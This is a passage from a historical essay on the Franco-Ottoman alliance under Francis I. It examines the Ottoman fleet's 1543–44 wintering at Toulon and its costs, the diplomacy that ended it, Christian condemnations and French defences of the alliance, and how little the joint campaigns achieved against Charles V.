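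According to Gamm, the heads of households were allowed to remain. The town kept its government. Its general council met on 16 September, eight days after the king's order, and Forget (1965), in *Notes et documents*, connects this meeting with the wintering. The council met again on 14 November, in the refectory of the Dominican friars. The day before, the consuls, who ran the town, had gone to Polin to complain that the foreigners were ruining the olive trees, which were "eaten" every day.

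Losing olive trees threatened the trade that helped Toulon pay for its bread. The town was short of grain, and Luccioni (2012), in a study of its economy, lists oil first among the goods its merchants sold, along with cloth, leather and small ships. A damaged olive tree also takes years to recover.

Polin went to court with a deputation from Toulon, and the king granted the town relief, which Gamm describes as a ten-year tax reduction. The town's 1544 inventory of its privileges recorded "fatigues" and damage to the inhabitants' goods and persons. In November of that year Francis acknowledged that Toulon was so barren that its people could not feed anyone else. The town had good reason to exaggerate its losses to get tax relief, but the king accepted its complaint even though he stood to lose revenue.

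### Bread for thirty thousand

Polin reckoned that the fleet needed 105,960 quintals of biscuit and bread between October 1543 and March 1544. A quintal was a hundred pounds, so this came to more than 4,000 tonnes. At the ration he gave, 32 ounces of biscuit per man per day, that would feed about 29,000 men for six months, which is close to the king's figure of 30,000. But Polin may have calculated the total from the ration and the official number of men, so the match does not independently confirm the king's figure. He was also defending himself in court and needed to show that he had kept the king's promises.

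When the biscuit from Marseille began to spoil, Barbarossa asked for grain so that his men could bake in Toulon. The French agreed, and to find enough, the king turned to towns far from the coast. On 1 December he demanded a loan of grain from Lyon, but the amount was so large that the merchant Antoine Vincent paid 6,000 livres instead. This was about half what the treasury had allowed La Forest for his whole embassy in 1535.

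Even Polin's total leaves out the last weeks of the stay. In May he had to hand over another 6,600 quintals that he had never promised, with less than an hour's notice from Barbarossa's men. They also needed food for the voyage home. Nobody has added up what the king spent on bread, grain and pay and what he lost in taxes, so the full cost of the winter is unknown.

### Did Toulon become a second Constantinople?

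In 1543 an anonymous correspondent in Lyon, some 300 kilometres from Toulon, wrote that anyone who saw Toulon would say it was Constantinople. Historians have repeated the remark ever since, but he may have been passing on what he had heard. We cannot learn from his comparison which Turkish customs people saw in the streets.

The most familiar claim is that the Ottomans used the cathedral as a mosque. Gamm repeats it, and writes that Toulon heard the call to prayer five times a day, but names no witness. The claim is plausible, since thousands of Muslims needed somewhere to pray, the cathedral was large, and the king had sent most of its congregation away. Neither Polin nor the consuls mention it in the papers Bouvier prints, but those papers are mainly about food, money and damage, so the omission does not disprove it. The Ottoman artist Matrakçı Nasuh painted the fleet in Toulon harbour,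 in a mid-century picture reproduced in History Today, but the picture is not evidence either way about the use of the cathedral.

The town and royal records in Bouvier's collection contain nothing about public sales of Christian captives, though popular histories also describe a market where the Ottomans sold them. There must have been captives in Toulon, because Barbarossa had raided the coast of Calabria on his way to France and used Christians as rowers. But he could have kept his captives rowing or taken them east to sell, so their presence is not evidence of a market.

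The claim that Ottoman coins circulated in the town is even harder to test. Some surely did, since the crews had brought what money they had from Constantinople. But they expected the king of France to pay them, and by May Barbarossa's soldiers were complaining that they had nothing to live on. Ottoman money therefore seems unlikely to have remained the main currency for eight months.

Praise for the Turks' good order comes largely from Frenchmen with a reason to give it. Martin du Bellay, the brother of Polin's patron, commended their behaviour in his memoirs. The historian Jacques Heers, whom Bouvier cites, regards this as part of the French effort to defend the alliance. Brantôme, a courtier who wrote lives of famous captains, marvelled at how Polin made the Turks obey and respect him, but he was repeating court talk, and Polin's own letters contradict him.

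Gamm says that Barbarossa's crews had orders to keep strict discipline and that nobody reported any incidents. This is too generous, because the consuls complained about the trees within weeks and the town later recorded harm to its people, though its phrase about goods and persons may be only a legal formula. Still, none of these sources describes a massacre or a sack, and Barbarossa would have been foolish to allow one in the port that was feeding him. The evacuation also helped keep the peace by leaving few families in the town for the soldiers to harm.

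### Raids on Spain and talks with Genoa

The best evidence for how the stay ended is a letter that Polin wrote to Francis from Toulon. Bouvier heads it 14 March 1544, but Polin closed it with the date 24 May. The later date must be right, because Polin described how the fleet would spend part of "this summer" and mentioned that he had just come from Marseille. That date also means the Ottomans stayed at least two months longer than the period covered by Polin's bread accounts.

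The day before, forty galleys had come back from a voyage to Spain and North Africa, led by a nephew of Barbarossa and by Salih Reis, one of Barbarossa's captains. They had sunk a ship full of soldiers and captured three others. According to modern accounts, they also raided the coast near Genoa. The Ottomans were therefore using Toulon as a base against Charles, as Francis had hoped, though with a little over a third of their galleys and without a French army.

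Francis treated Genoa with surprising caution. He had wanted to conquer the city in 1535, and the sultan had offered him a hundred galleys against it in 1542. Now that he had a larger fleet within reach, he asked the Genoese for money and a promise of neutrality. Polin and the governor of Provence were to treat them as enemies if they refused. The Genoese kept the two men talking and then sent an ambassador to the king. Polin wrote to ask whether it was better to have the Genoese as open enemies or as the disguised ones they already were. Barbarossa would spare them only on a written order, so that nobody could later say he had done so on his own account.

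Barbarossa was also in contact with Andrea Doria, Charles's admiral and the most powerful man in Genoa. Doria had sent presents to him and his household and had made larger offers to get him to break with the French. Barbarossa told Polin that he was only trying to trick Doria, who was too careful to bring any galleys to a meeting. Polin didn't expect Barbarossa to change sides, but admitted he could not be sure, since the Ottomans acted only when they saw an immediate profit.

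These contacts may simply have been negotiations over a ransom. The corsair Turgut, whom Europeans called Dragut, had been a prisoner of the Dorias since 1540, when Andrea's nephew Giannettino captured him off Corsica. Barbarossa ransomed him in 1544 for a sum that modern accounts usually put at 3,500 ducats. Some of them say Barbarossa threatened to attack Genoa if the Genoese refused. Polin does not mention Turgut in the letter, but a ransom would explain why the two admirals were exchanging messages and presents without either planning treason. Turgut went on to command Ottoman fleets against Charles, and in 1553 he helped the French invade Corsica.

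### Why was there no spring campaign?

By late May the allies had a better opportunity at sea than ever before. Polin expected twenty more ships from Algiers, and others from the island of Djerba and the Aegean. He told the king that with these ships the allies could divide their fleet in two, and even the weaker half would be stronger than the emperor's fleet.

Francis did not have the army he had promised. Polin had to tell Barbarossa that "incredible" expenses prevented the king from supporting the fleet as he had intended. Barbarossa replied that he would go wherever Francis ordered, with or without strong support, though he thought the preparations did not match the size of his force. The French galleys were not ready either. Polin was still looking for men to equip them, and some of his ships were waiting for money and for sailors from Normandy.

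Lack of money also kept the king from exploiting his one great success on land. In April the count of Enghien, who had brought the French galleys to Nice the year before, beat the imperial army at Ceresole in Piedmont. The victory was a chance to march on Milan while the Ottomans attacked Genoa or Naples, but according to Bouvier, Francis could not send Enghien the money and reinforcements he needed to advance. Francis also needed troops in the north, where Charles and Henry VIII were preparing to invade France.

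Francis therefore wanted the fleet to spend part of the summer on the French coast. Polin argued that even if the Ottomans only waited at the islands of Hyères until the French galleys were ready, they would keep the enemy in great fear and put it to great expense. He may have been right, but the waiting also cost Francis money, and the Ottoman soldiers would not wait without pay. On the day Polin wrote, they came to his lodging three times, shouting that he had brought them from Constantinople and must see that they got paid. Barbarossa spoke kindly to him, but Polin suspected that Barbarossa and the soldiers were acting together.

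### The 800,000 écus

The fleet left around the end of May. Modern accounts usually say that Francis paid Barbarossa 800,000 écus to leave, but they rarely give a source for the figure. No paper in Bouvier's collection gives that sum. It would have been a large share of what Polin said Suleiman had spent on the fleet.

Such a payment cannot have reached Toulon before 24 May, because on that date Polin was still begging the king to send the treasurer and thought he would have to lend the soldiers some money until then. The treasurer may have arrived with a great deal of silver and gold in the next few days, or the figure may cover more than one payment. It could also be somebody's estimate of everything the king spent on the fleet, including food. Until someone traces the figure to a record from the time, it should not count as the price of Barbarossa's departure.

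The money may not have been a bribe, since Gamm points out that Francis owed it for services he had requested. She also reports that Francis's supplies did not arrive, so Barbarossa's men seized five ships in the bay and took the food they needed.

Bouvier believes the king ran out of money and dismissed Barbarossa in the spring. The May letter does not quite fit this, because Polin thought Francis still wanted the fleet to stay for part of the summer. But Polin also wrote that the fleet was about to leave. Perhaps Francis changed his mind, or Barbarossa grew tired of waiting for French galleys and a French army.

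### What Maurand saw

Polin had to go with Barbarossa, and admitted that he was being taken to Constantinople to give Suleiman an account of what had happened. Bouvier shows from this admission that the journey was not a solemn embassy to thank the sultan, as later writers described it.

Jérôme Maurand, a priest from Antibes, sailed as Polin's chaplain and wrote about the voyage in Italian. Travelogues' *Itinéraire de Jérome Maurand d'Antibes à Constantinople*, an online description of his book, mentions five French galleys. Bouvier, who compared Maurand's account with Polin's, names only two, the *Réale* and the *Saint-Pierre*, and places them in the middle of the Ottoman fleet.

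The fleet attacked Talamone and Port'Ercole on the Tuscan coast, then Ischia, Procida and Pozzuoli near Naples. It went on to Policastro, further south, and to Lipari, an island off Sicily whose fortress people thought impregnable. At one castle the garrison surrendered unconditionally, and Maurand saw Barbarossa put everyone in chains. Envoys from a besieged castle returned without getting what they wanted from him. By modern accounts, Barbarossa enslaved most of the people of Lipari.

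At Policastro a gentleman brought a present to Polin, Francis's ambassador, and Barbarossa chained the visitor up as well. Maurand writes that Polin "very wisely" behaved as if he knew nothing about it. Maurand admired Polin, his employer, and had no reason to make him look helpless, so this is strong evidence that the French could not restrain Barbarossa, even though the sultan had told his admiral to take the king's instructions.

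Polin later gave the judges a more flattering account, saying he had persuaded Barbarossa to follow the enemy's coast and spare the lands of the pope and the king's friends. The raids, he claimed, forced the enemy to spend more than 200,000 écus a month on soldiers and coastal garrisons. Bouvier accepts part of this, because the places Maurand names did belong to Charles or his allies. But Barbarossa would have found plunder there without French advice, and Polin does not explain how he arrived at the figure.

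Polin may also have made the campaign sound longer than it was. In his defence, he said that the fleet did not pass the Strait of Messina until August and kept raiding Calabria until late September. But Bouvier dates Polin's parting from Barbarossa to 16 July, which conflicts with the August date because Polin says they parted some time after passing the strait.

Polin persuaded Barbarossa to let him leave the fleet, saying he needed to get home before winter to tell Francis what help to expect from the sultan for the rest of the war. Barbarossa sent him ahead with his steward and a letter certifying the supplies the French had delivered. Bouvier thinks Polin was afraid for his life and did not want to face Suleiman and Barbarossa together. Polin reached Constantinople in August and was back in Toulon at the beginning of October, by modern accounts, but by then Francis had made peace.

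### The Peace of Crépy

Charles invaded Champagne in the summer of 1544 and came close enough to frighten Parisians, while Henry VIII besieged Boulogne. Francis and Charles were both running out of money. On 18 September they made peace at Crépy without Henry, who took Boulogne and went on fighting.

Francis gave up his claims to Naples, Flanders and Artois, and Charles gave up his claim to the duchy of Burgundy. Each agreed to return what he had taken since the truce of 1538. Francis's younger son, the duke of Orléans, was to marry either Charles's daughter, who would bring him the Low Countries, or Ferdinand's daughter, who would bring him Milan. In return Francis promised 10,000 infantry and 600 heavy cavalry to fight the Turks.

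This was a worse abandonment than the truce of 1538. Polin had assured Suleiman in 1542 that Francis would not make a separate peace, and Francis had now promised troops against the ally whose ships he had sheltered and fed only four months earlier. He did wait until the fleet had left France, so he did not trap it there.

Francis never sent them. Charles chose to offer Milan with Ferdinand's daughter, but Orléans died in September 1545, before the wedding, and Charles kept the duchy. Francis had given up his ally for the marriage, and he had no more chance of getting Milan than before he went to war.

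### From Crépy to the king's death

Suleiman was angry, but he did not break with France. He had taken several important fortresses in Hungary in 1543, and he could make his own terms with the Habsburgs. Charles wanted peace in the east so that he could deal with the German Protestants. In 1545 he sent Gerard Veltwyck to Constantinople, and Francis sent Jean de Monluc, who had sailed with Barbarossa in 1536, to help arrange a truce. By mediating, Francis could appear to keep his promise to Charles without attacking the sultan. The Habsburgs obtained a short truce that November.

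Barbarossa died in 1546 without recovering Tunis. That year Charles went to war with the German Protestants, and Francis began to fear what the emperor would do if he won. Francis sent a new ambassador, Gabriel de Luetz, baron d'Aramon, to persuade Suleiman to attack the Habsburgs again. But Francis died on 31 March 1547, before d'Aramon could obtain anything. In June the sultan granted Charles and Ferdinand a five-year truce, for which Ferdinand agreed to pay him 30,000 ducats a year.

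## How did Christians condemn the alliance, and how did France defend it?

Few people disputed in principle that Christians must not ally with unbelievers against other Christians, and Francis's enemies accused him of breaking this rule. The argument also involved two related customs. Christian rulers were not supposed to attack the lands of a prince who was away fighting Muslims, and a Catholic who had dealings with heretics risked the same penalty as the heretics.

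The main rule did not forbid embassies, truces or trade with the sultan, so to prove his case Charles had to show that Francis had asked the Ottomans to attack Christians. The French spent much of their effort answering a different charge, that the king should not have been talking to the sultan at all.

### The Habsburg case

Francis expected criticism when La Forest left for Constantinople in 1535. According to *No great glory in chasing a pirate* (2020), a study of how rulers manipulated the news that year, he publicised a list of recent Christian embassies to the Porte, many of them from the Habsburgs. Charles answered that his own embassies were lawful because he always told the pope first and sent them to defend Christendom. Abroad, people laughed at the French claim that they only wanted a trade agreement. Henry VIII smiled when he mentioned it, and his minister Thomas Cromwell said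 Francis would call on the Devil as well as the Turk to recover Milan. The pope's ambassador in France was kinder and thought the French were acting out of fear.

Charles's officials used the rule again after the murder of Rincon and Fregoso in 1541. They argued that a truce between Christians did not protect two men on their way to negotiate with "the common enemy of Christendom". Del Vasto, whom the French blamed for the murders, wrote a defence for the pope to hear. He also asked the imperial assembly, or diet, to have it read aloud and published in Latin and French. Guillaume du Bellay got a copy from a spy before del Vasto sent it, and wrote an answer in both languages.

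At the diet of Speyer in 1542, the German princes heard Charles's opening proclamation, then statements from Francis, del Vasto and Mary of Hungary, Charles's sister and governor of the Low Countries. The princes concluded that Suleiman was winning because Christians were divided, and demanded peace and military help from both Charles and Francis. Charles fared better than Francis because he promised to fight in Hungary, a promise Francis called a smokescreen.

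Charles set out his case most fully in a public letter to Pope Paul III, dated 28 August 1542, about seven weeks after Francis declared war. It appeared in many languages. In May the pope had called on both kings, the "two pillars" of Christendom, to make peace, and Charles resented being treated as Francis's equal. He complained that Paul was behaving like the father of the prodigal son, when the story that fitted was Cain and Abel. He made four main charges about Francis's allies:

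- Francis had asked Suleiman to attack Christians.
- French policy had caused the fall of Buda and the loss of much of Hungary.
- By starting a war in July, Francis had stopped Charles from going to fight Suleiman.
- Francis had supported John Zapolya, who had incurred excommunication by putting himself under the sultan's protection, and had also allied with German Protestants.

Charles concluded that the pope had a duty to declare war on Francis.

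He was right about the Hungarian campaign, since Francis had timed his declaration of war partly so that it would come before the campaign. The charge about Buda is weaker. Suleiman went there in 1541 because Ferdinand was trying to take Hungary from Zapolya's infant son, and the pope had written in May that Ferdinand's attack had driven the Hungarians to ask for Turkish protection. Charles also sailed to Algiers that autumn instead of helping Hungary. According to *A masterclass in justification*, his opponents accused him for the rest of his life of running away from Suleiman.

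At another diet, in Nuremberg, Charles's side told the princes to protect themselves from Francis as much as from Suleiman, because the two were "one and the same thing", a phrase the Habsburgs normally used for Charles and Ferdinand. An Italian pamphlet compared Francis to Catiline, the Roman conspirator, and one of Charles's supporters wrote another pamphlet while pretending to be French. French printers reissued tracts from 1536 as if they concerned "the present war". Luther called Francis *turcissimus*, or "most Turkish", as Petris notes in *Servez vous des corps des Turcs, et laissez les ames aux theologiens*, an essay on Guillaume du Bellay's brother Jean, a cardinal and diplomat.

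Despite this abuse, the rulers called each other's alliances "dishonest" or "dishonourable" and avoided words like "unholy". *A masterclass in justification* suggests that they held back because they all had compromising partners of their own and knew that their enemies would turn any stronger language against them.

### Self-defence

Guillaume du Bellay made the best legal argument for the alliance in a tract of the 1530s, written as a letter to a German on Charles's side. He argued that canon law allowed a prince to accept help from foreign princes of a different religion if others had robbed and weakened him.

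The argument of self-defence fits 1525 well, when Charles was holding Francis prisoner and demanding Burgundy, but it fits 1542 badly, because Francis declared war first. In a long reply to Charles, printed in 1543, Francis claimed that he wanted only to defend his lands and rights, among which he counted Milan, Naples, Luxembourg, Navarre, Roussillon, Piedmont and parts of the Low Countries. If recovering all of these was self-defence, he could have justified almost any war against Charles. He had given up his Italian claims by treaty in 1529, and he had taken Piedmont from his uncle, the duke of Savoy.

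The argument still persuaded some people who feared Charles more than they cared about who had started the war. Paolo Giovio, who usually favoured the Habsburgs, wrote around June 1542 that Francis's friendship with Suleiman was partly excusable because Venice and the pope would not help him against Charles. In February 1543 Ferrante Gonzaga, one of Charles's commanders, advised Charles to defend Hungary if Suleiman invaded. Gonzaga argued that people would praise Charles for this, but that if he fought France they would accuse him of wanting to dominate Europe, and other states would take sides to keep the balance of power.

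Blaise de Monluc defended the alliance in his memoirs without appealing to canon law. He wrote that a man could make arrows out of any wood against an enemy, and that he would gladly call up every spirit in hell to break the head of someone who wanted to break his. He was thinking of the Ottoman fleet's arrival at Nice, although some modern accounts date the remark to 1540. Cromwell had jokingly said much the same of Francis.

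### Precedent

After the siege of Nice, Francis sent Blaise's brother, Jean de Monluc, to defend the joint campaign abroad. In a speech written for several Italian and German courts, Jean listed biblical and historical examples of rulers who had allied with people of another faith to defend themselves. He told the Venetians that such alliances deserved praise and did not need excuses.

Other French writers defended the alliance in print. In 1543 the scholar and printer Étienne Dolet compared it with Charles's dealings with Persia and Tunis, and argued that a prince should be free to ally with another of any religion. In 1544 François de Sagon retold the parable of the Good Samaritan, with Francis as the wounded traveller, Charles as the thieves and Suleiman as the foreigner who stops to help.

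The examples show that Christian rulers often dealt with Muslims, but a truce is not a precedent for joining them in besieging a Christian town. Sagon's parable has the same weakness, since the Samaritan bandages the traveller and pays for his lodging but does not try to seize the thieves' property.

Monluc also cited more recent evidence, claiming that the allied fleet had targeted only the emperor and had shown more mercy than any Christian fleet. He said it had spared Venice, Genoa, Siena and the pope's lands at the king's request. Barbarossa did spare Rome, though only after sacking Reggio, and the Italian Claudio Tolomei remarked that this was "a new religion" nobody had known about. But Nice, which the fleet attacked, belonged to the duke of Savoy, not to Charles, and Barbarossa's targets the next summer included the Sienese ports of Talamone and Port'Ercole.

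### The right to talk to anyone

Francis also based his defence on the law of nations (*droit des gens*), the customs that all peoples were supposed to observe with one another. This law included a right to communicate with foreigners. In his printed reply, he accused Charles's side of treating the Turks as a different species, worse than savages. He wrote that the Turks differed in faith and customs, but that such differences were natural among human beings and did not deprive anyone of human rights. He added that his friendship with the sultan allowed him to protect the holy places in Jerusalem and the Christians in Ottoman lands.

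Guillaume du Bellay had used the same idea more sarcastically in a letter to the Germans that he translated for the king. He asked whether Francis was supposed to get the Habsburgs' permission before he sent or received an ambassador, and whether he should assault an envoy to please them when they had sent several of their own to the same court.

This argument barely answers the case against Francis, though it is the most modern-sounding of the French arguments and may be the most attractive. Charles had already conceded the principle in 1535, and a right to exchange ambassadors does not include a right to ask for a fleet. Francis also had no formal rights over the holy places in Jerusalem, though he may have interceded for Christians there.

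### Denial

The French also denied or played down what they had asked the sultan to do, and their accounts conflicted. They first told Henry VIII and the German princes that Rincon and Fregoso had gone to arrange a long truce, so that Suleiman would leave Christendom alone. When Francis declared war, he said they were travelling to Venice on his business and did not mention the Ottomans. In 1543 he admitted that they had been travelling to conclude an alliance with Suleiman, but said it would have brought peace to Hungary and the German border. None of these accounts included the two hundred galleys Francis had requested in 1540.

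In his boldest denial, made in the same reply, Francis wrote that calling on Suleiman to attack Christendom would be a grievous sin, and also a mistake, because he might end up taking orders from a Muslim ruler. Yet in 1543 the sultan's fleet was sailing west at Francis's request, "to destroy your enemies", as Suleiman put it. Francis could have defended his statement only by separating Charles from Christendom, as he tried to do when he reported that the Turks had told him they had no quarrel with Christians in general, only with Charles and Ferdinand. Guillaume du Bellay had argued along these lines since 1532, when he told the Germans that the war in Hungary was a private dispute between Ferdinand and Zapolya. The Venetians, whom Suleiman had attacked at Corfu in 1537, had good reason to doubt the Turks' assurance.

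After Nice, France could no longer deny the alliance. In December 1543 the chancellor, François Olivier, prepared Jean du Bellay for an embassy to the next diet at Speyer. In a memorandum that Petris quotes, Olivier warned him to expect the complaint that the king had brought in the most powerful Turkish fleet anyone remembered in those waters, lodged it in his ports, supplied it, and was keeping it to attack Charles again the next year. All of this was true, and Olivier gave du Bellay arguments to excuse the king's actions.

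Jean du Bellay's own opinion is hard to determine. Early in 1544 he wrote a Latin ode that called Suleiman an "impious firebrand" and begged Charles, Francis and Henry to turn their armies on him. Eleven years later, when the Ottomans were again helping France, he advised Montmorency to use the Turks' bodies and leave their souls to the theologians. Petris warns against reading the ode as a sign that du Bellay had become a man of peace, and compares his attitude to Blaise de Monluc's. Du Bellay treated the Turks much as he treated German Protestants, as people France could use to weaken Charles.

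### Charles's own partners

Charles had Muslim partners too. One was Muley Hassan of Tunis, and *No great glory in chasing a pirate* describes the side that won there in 1535 as a Christian-Muslim coalition. By modern accounts, Charles also sent envoys to Shah Tahmasp of Persia in 1525 and 1529, asking him to attack the Ottomans. Dolet was right that these dealings resembled Francis's in one respect, but Charles's were both directed against other Muslims, so they did not break the rule he accused Francis of breaking.

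The Habsburgs' talks with Suleiman himself were more awkward. They had offered him tribute in exchange for Hungary, and in January 1543 Charles wrote to his chief adviser, Granvelle, about secret negotiations with the sultan. Rulers could lawfully seek a truce, but bargaining with Suleiman made it harder for Charles to call him Christendom's perpetual enemy.

Charles's alliances with Protestants were the real problem. On 11 February 1543 he made a treaty with Henry VIII to attack Francis, a Catholic king. Henry had divorced Charles's aunt, and the pope regarded him as a heretic and had excommunicated him. Charles had to promise to defend Henry against anyone, even the pope, and the English text called Henry head of the Church in England. Charles tried to avoid both concessions. During the negotiations Henry reminded him that the English had not sacked Rome and taken a pope prisoner, as Charles's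 troops had in 1527.

This was very hard to defend by the standards Charles applied to Francis. Charles blamed the pope, saying he had warned him that he could not face France alone. In private he was less sure of himself. As he left Spain in May 1543, he wrote to his son Philip that the journey endangered his honour, reputation, life and finances, and he prayed that it would not also endanger his soul.

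### Why Paul III would not condemn Francis

The pope immediately denounced Charles's treaty with Henry, calling Henry the "son of perdition and of Satan" and demanding that Charles break with him. But he refused Charles's repeated requests to condemn the Franco-Ottoman alliance, and gave several reasons.

One of Pope Paul III's reasons for not condemning Francis was lack of proof. In February 1543 he told Charles's ambassador that the Church does not judge what is hidden. This was a fair point then, because Charles's side had said the year before that the French were preparing their ports for an Ottoman fleet, and none had come. By June, when Paul met Charles at Busseto, an Ottoman fleet was off Messina, but Paul still insisted that there was no evidence of a joint attack.

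He also said that he would have to condemn everyone, because the king of Poland, Ferdinand and Charles had all negotiated with Suleiman. He blamed Charles the most because an emperor had greater duties. This argument works against the charge that Francis had talked to the Turks, but not the charge that he had invited them to attack.

Pope Paul III's most serious reason for not siding with Charles was that Francis might then leave the Catholic Church. The worry was reasonable, since Henry VIII had left only a decade earlier. Nothing suggests that Francis planned to leave, but the French had good reason to keep the pope uncertain.

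Paul could explain treating the two alliances differently by the traditional view, which he held, that heretics, who had turned away from the true God, were worse than infidels, who had never known him. By that standard, Charles's treaty with Henry was worse than anything Francis had signed. Charles's supporters replied that the pope was a hypocrite.

They had some reason to. Paul claimed to be neutral, but he had tried to form an Italian league against Charles as early as 1541. He also wanted Milan for his family, the Farnese. Charles was willing to sell it in 1543, but they could not agree on terms. In April 1544, Barbarossa's fleet was still at Toulon, and nobody could doubt that the French and Ottomans were fighting together. Yet that month the pope's envoy in Venice joined the French and Ottoman ambassadors in urging the republic to enter a coalition against Charles. Paul kept to his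 policy long after he received the proof he had asked for, so lack of proof cannot have been his main reason. He probably did fear another schism, but he also feared Charles and had something to gain from weakening him.

### Who acted on the outrage?

Many people in Italy complained, but governments changed little. Venice stayed neutral. Taking a side could be dangerous at home, where supporters of France lived among supporters of the emperor. In May 1542 an official in Modena was frightened to see children fighting with wooden weapons as French and imperial squadrons, because he thought their parents might start fighting too.

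Italian opinion turned against Francis in the summer of 1543. When Barbarossa raided the coast in June, some Italians blamed Charles for provoking him, but they became more critical of Francis as they heard that Marseille had warmly welcomed the fleet and that the allies had attacked Nice. Giovio had warned Francis that Italians would be disgusted to see turbans among the white crosses that French soldiers wore. In Rome that winter, cardinals on Charles's side told stories of Christian slaves on sale in the markets of Toulon and of churches turned into mosques. Cardinals on the French side answered that the king had no choice. An observer said the cardinals should all be forgiven, since hungry dogs naturally bark.

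Henry VIII went to war with France, but it seems unlikely that the alliance shocked him. He had smiled at the French excuses in 1535, and when the French ambassador asked him to condemn Rincon's murder, he would only call it "very strange".

The German princes did the most harm to Francis. When they met Charles at Speyer in February 1544, they wanted his help against another Ottoman invasion. He offered to suspend the persecution of Lutherans and help fight Suleiman if the princes first helped him defeat France, and they accepted. They also refused Jean de Monluc a safe-conduct to come and argue the French case, so France had to rely on print. The king's printer, Robert Estienne, published several pieces by Jean du Bellay that year. Du Bellay's *Oraison… aux… seigneurs, et à tous les estats du sainct Empire* addressed the princes at Speyer, and his *Response a une epistre envoyee de Spire*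 answered a letter from a German secretary there. Charles invaded Champagne that summer.

The princes had other reasons besides disgust to vote against France. Charles was offering the Protestants among them toleration, which Francis could not give them, and all of them needed protection from Suleiman. But the alliance made it much easier for Charles to present war with France as the first step towards war with the Turks. He had failed to convince the princes in 1542 that Francis was chiefly to blame, but that was before Nice and Toulon. When Paul III condemned Charles's bargain with the Protestants, Luther and Calvin both defended the emperor.

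Francis had already lost one German ally, the duke of Cleves, because Charles defeated the duke in 1543 and the French failed to protect him. Outrage over the Ottoman alliance had little to do with it. Germans noticed the French failure, and in *Adversus Jacobi Omphalii maledicta* du Bellay had to defend the king against a German lawyer he had argued with about the affair on his way out of Cologne. Francis also kept seeking the friendship of Protestant rulers. According to Potter's *Inventaire des lettres missives de François Ier*, he told his envoy to Denmark in January 1545 to present him to its Lutheran king as a good friend and ally, though the instruction doesn't show whether the Danes saw him that way.

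The damage in Germany did not last. When war broke out again in 1552, Francis's son Henry II had both Suleiman and German Protestant princes on his side, while Charles again relied on Protestants and Muslims as well as Catholics. Even so, the French seem to have been embarrassed about 1543. In his memoirs, Martin du Bellay mentions Barbarossa only a few times, and briefly, but attacks Charles at length for allying with heretics.

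The Ottomans said less about religion. When Suleiman hesitated in 1542, he objected that Francis might make a separate peace, not that Francis was a Christian.

### Later critics

Some of the best-known attacks and defences date from later reigns. The *Apologie* against Charles's supporters "on the coming of the Turk", which modern accounts credit to the scholar Pierre Danès, must have been written for Henry II, because Francis was already dead when it appeared. The Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense date the Latin version to 1551, and the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's entry for the French version, *Apologie, faicte par un serviteur du Roy, contre les calomnies des Imperiaulx*, gives 1552 and no author. Modern accounts still often list it among the defences of Francis.

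By the end of the century, even Frenchmen who disliked the Habsburgs had turned against the alliance. François de La Noue, a Protestant soldier, wrote in 1587 that it had diminished the glory and power of a flourishing kingdom. The Italian writer Giovanni Botero called it "a vile, infamous, diabolical treaty" and blamed it for the extinction of the Valois, Francis's dynasty. La Noue was at least making a political claim, though the civil wars of his own time had done far more to weaken France. No evidence could confirm or refute the divine punishment Botero described.

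Christian condemnation did not change French policy. *Franco-Ottoman Diplomacy during the French Wars of Religion, 1559-1610* (2020) finds that the French court kept up the alliance throughout its wars between Catholics and Protestants because the Ottoman Empire was central to how it thought about foreign affairs.

Historians went on judging Francis long after that. Witzel complains that nineteenth-century liberals merely replaced the Turk who oppressed Christianity with the Turk who oppressed liberty. He also criticises the twentieth-century historian Dorothy Vaughan for writing that the Ottomans raided French villages for galley slaves and sold them in the market at Toulon. He calls this story unsubstantiated and contrary to accounts from the time. He is probably right about the villages, but Charles's cardinals were already telling the story of the slave market at the time.

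## How much did the alliance achieve against Charles V?

The alliance won Francis almost no land. When he died in 1547, Charles still held Milan and Naples and was still allied with Genoa. Francis had kept Turin and part of Piedmont, but he had invaded Piedmont in 1536, before any Ottoman fleet was ready to help him.

Although the allies carried out few joint operations, the alliance could still have weakened Charles, because he had to divide his forces and money between separate wars against each of them. Francis could benefit from this even if French and Ottoman troops never fought together.

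### The joint operations

The table leaves out 1538 to 1541, when Francis was at truce with Charles.

| Year | What the allies planned | Who came | How late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1536 | An Ottoman fleet to support Francis's war over Milan | Barbarossa with 36 ships in Calabria; 12 French galleys and 7 vessels from Algiers off Spain | Barbarossa landed about seven months after Francis invaded Savoy | One town sacked in Calabria; a failed attack on Ibiza |
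| 1537 | A French army in Lombardy, an Ottoman army in Naples, and the two fleets together | Suleiman's army and fleet; 12 French galleys | The galleys came about six weeks after the landing in Apulia, and the French army crossed the Alps in October | Two weeks of raiding in Apulia, then a failed siege of Corfu |
| 1542 | 150 Ottoman and 40 French galleys, with land attacks from both sides | The French alone | The Ottoman fleet came a year late | The French failed to take Perpignan |
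| 1543 | The same plan, with food waiting in Provence | About 110 Ottoman galleys and a French fleet | The siege of Nice began five weeks after the Ottomans first passed the town | The allies took the town, failed to take the citadel and left |
| 1544 | A spring offensive with a large French army | The Ottoman fleet, already at Toulon | French galleys still lacked crews in late May | Raids by 40 Ottoman galleys; the fleet went home |

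The Ottomans were late in 1536 and 1542, and the French in 1537, 1543 and 1544. The only place the allies captured together was the lower town of Nice, which they held for sixteen days. In these years, no French army marched on Milan while an Ottoman army was in Naples, which was the combination Charles had most reason to fear.

### Why the allies kept missing each other

A fast courier needed about five weeks to get from the French court to the sultan. Francis's secretary Nicoletto left on 8 April 1541 and reached Constantinople on 13 May, according to a Habsburg report that Ursu cites, and the king's letter of June 1537 took about as long to reach Albania. A question and its answer therefore took at least ten weeks, plus the time each court spent discussing them. Ambassadors, who travelled with presents and an escort, were much slower. The sultan might also be away in Persia or Hungary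 when they arrived.

Galleys could fight only from spring to early autumn. Barbarossa's voyage to Marseille in 1543 took about three months, because he raided the coast on the way. If a fleet left in April, took that long in each direction and had to be home by October, it could spend only a few weeks off Provence or Genoa. A delay that would matter little to an army could therefore use up most of the fleet's time there.

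The fleet could not simply wait for its ally either, because it needed so much food and water. Bouvier's estimate of its crews and the ration Polin gave imply that it used 550 quintals of biscuit a day, more than 20 tonnes. During the month it waited between its first appearance off Nice and its return, it would have used about 16,500 quintals. The rowers also needed a lot of water, and the crowded galleys had little room for barrels, so the fleet had to keep putting in to shore.

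The Ottomans supplied their armies very well on land. In *Europe Facing East in the Age of Ottoman Power*, Tracy describes how they stored wheat, barley and biscuit in depots along the army's route and paid local suppliers in silver. He estimates that they could march an army about 950 miles to Vienna, while a Habsburg army might manage 350 miles. But the sultan had no depots in Provence, so his fleet there depended on French officials, who were often short of money and had not prepared.

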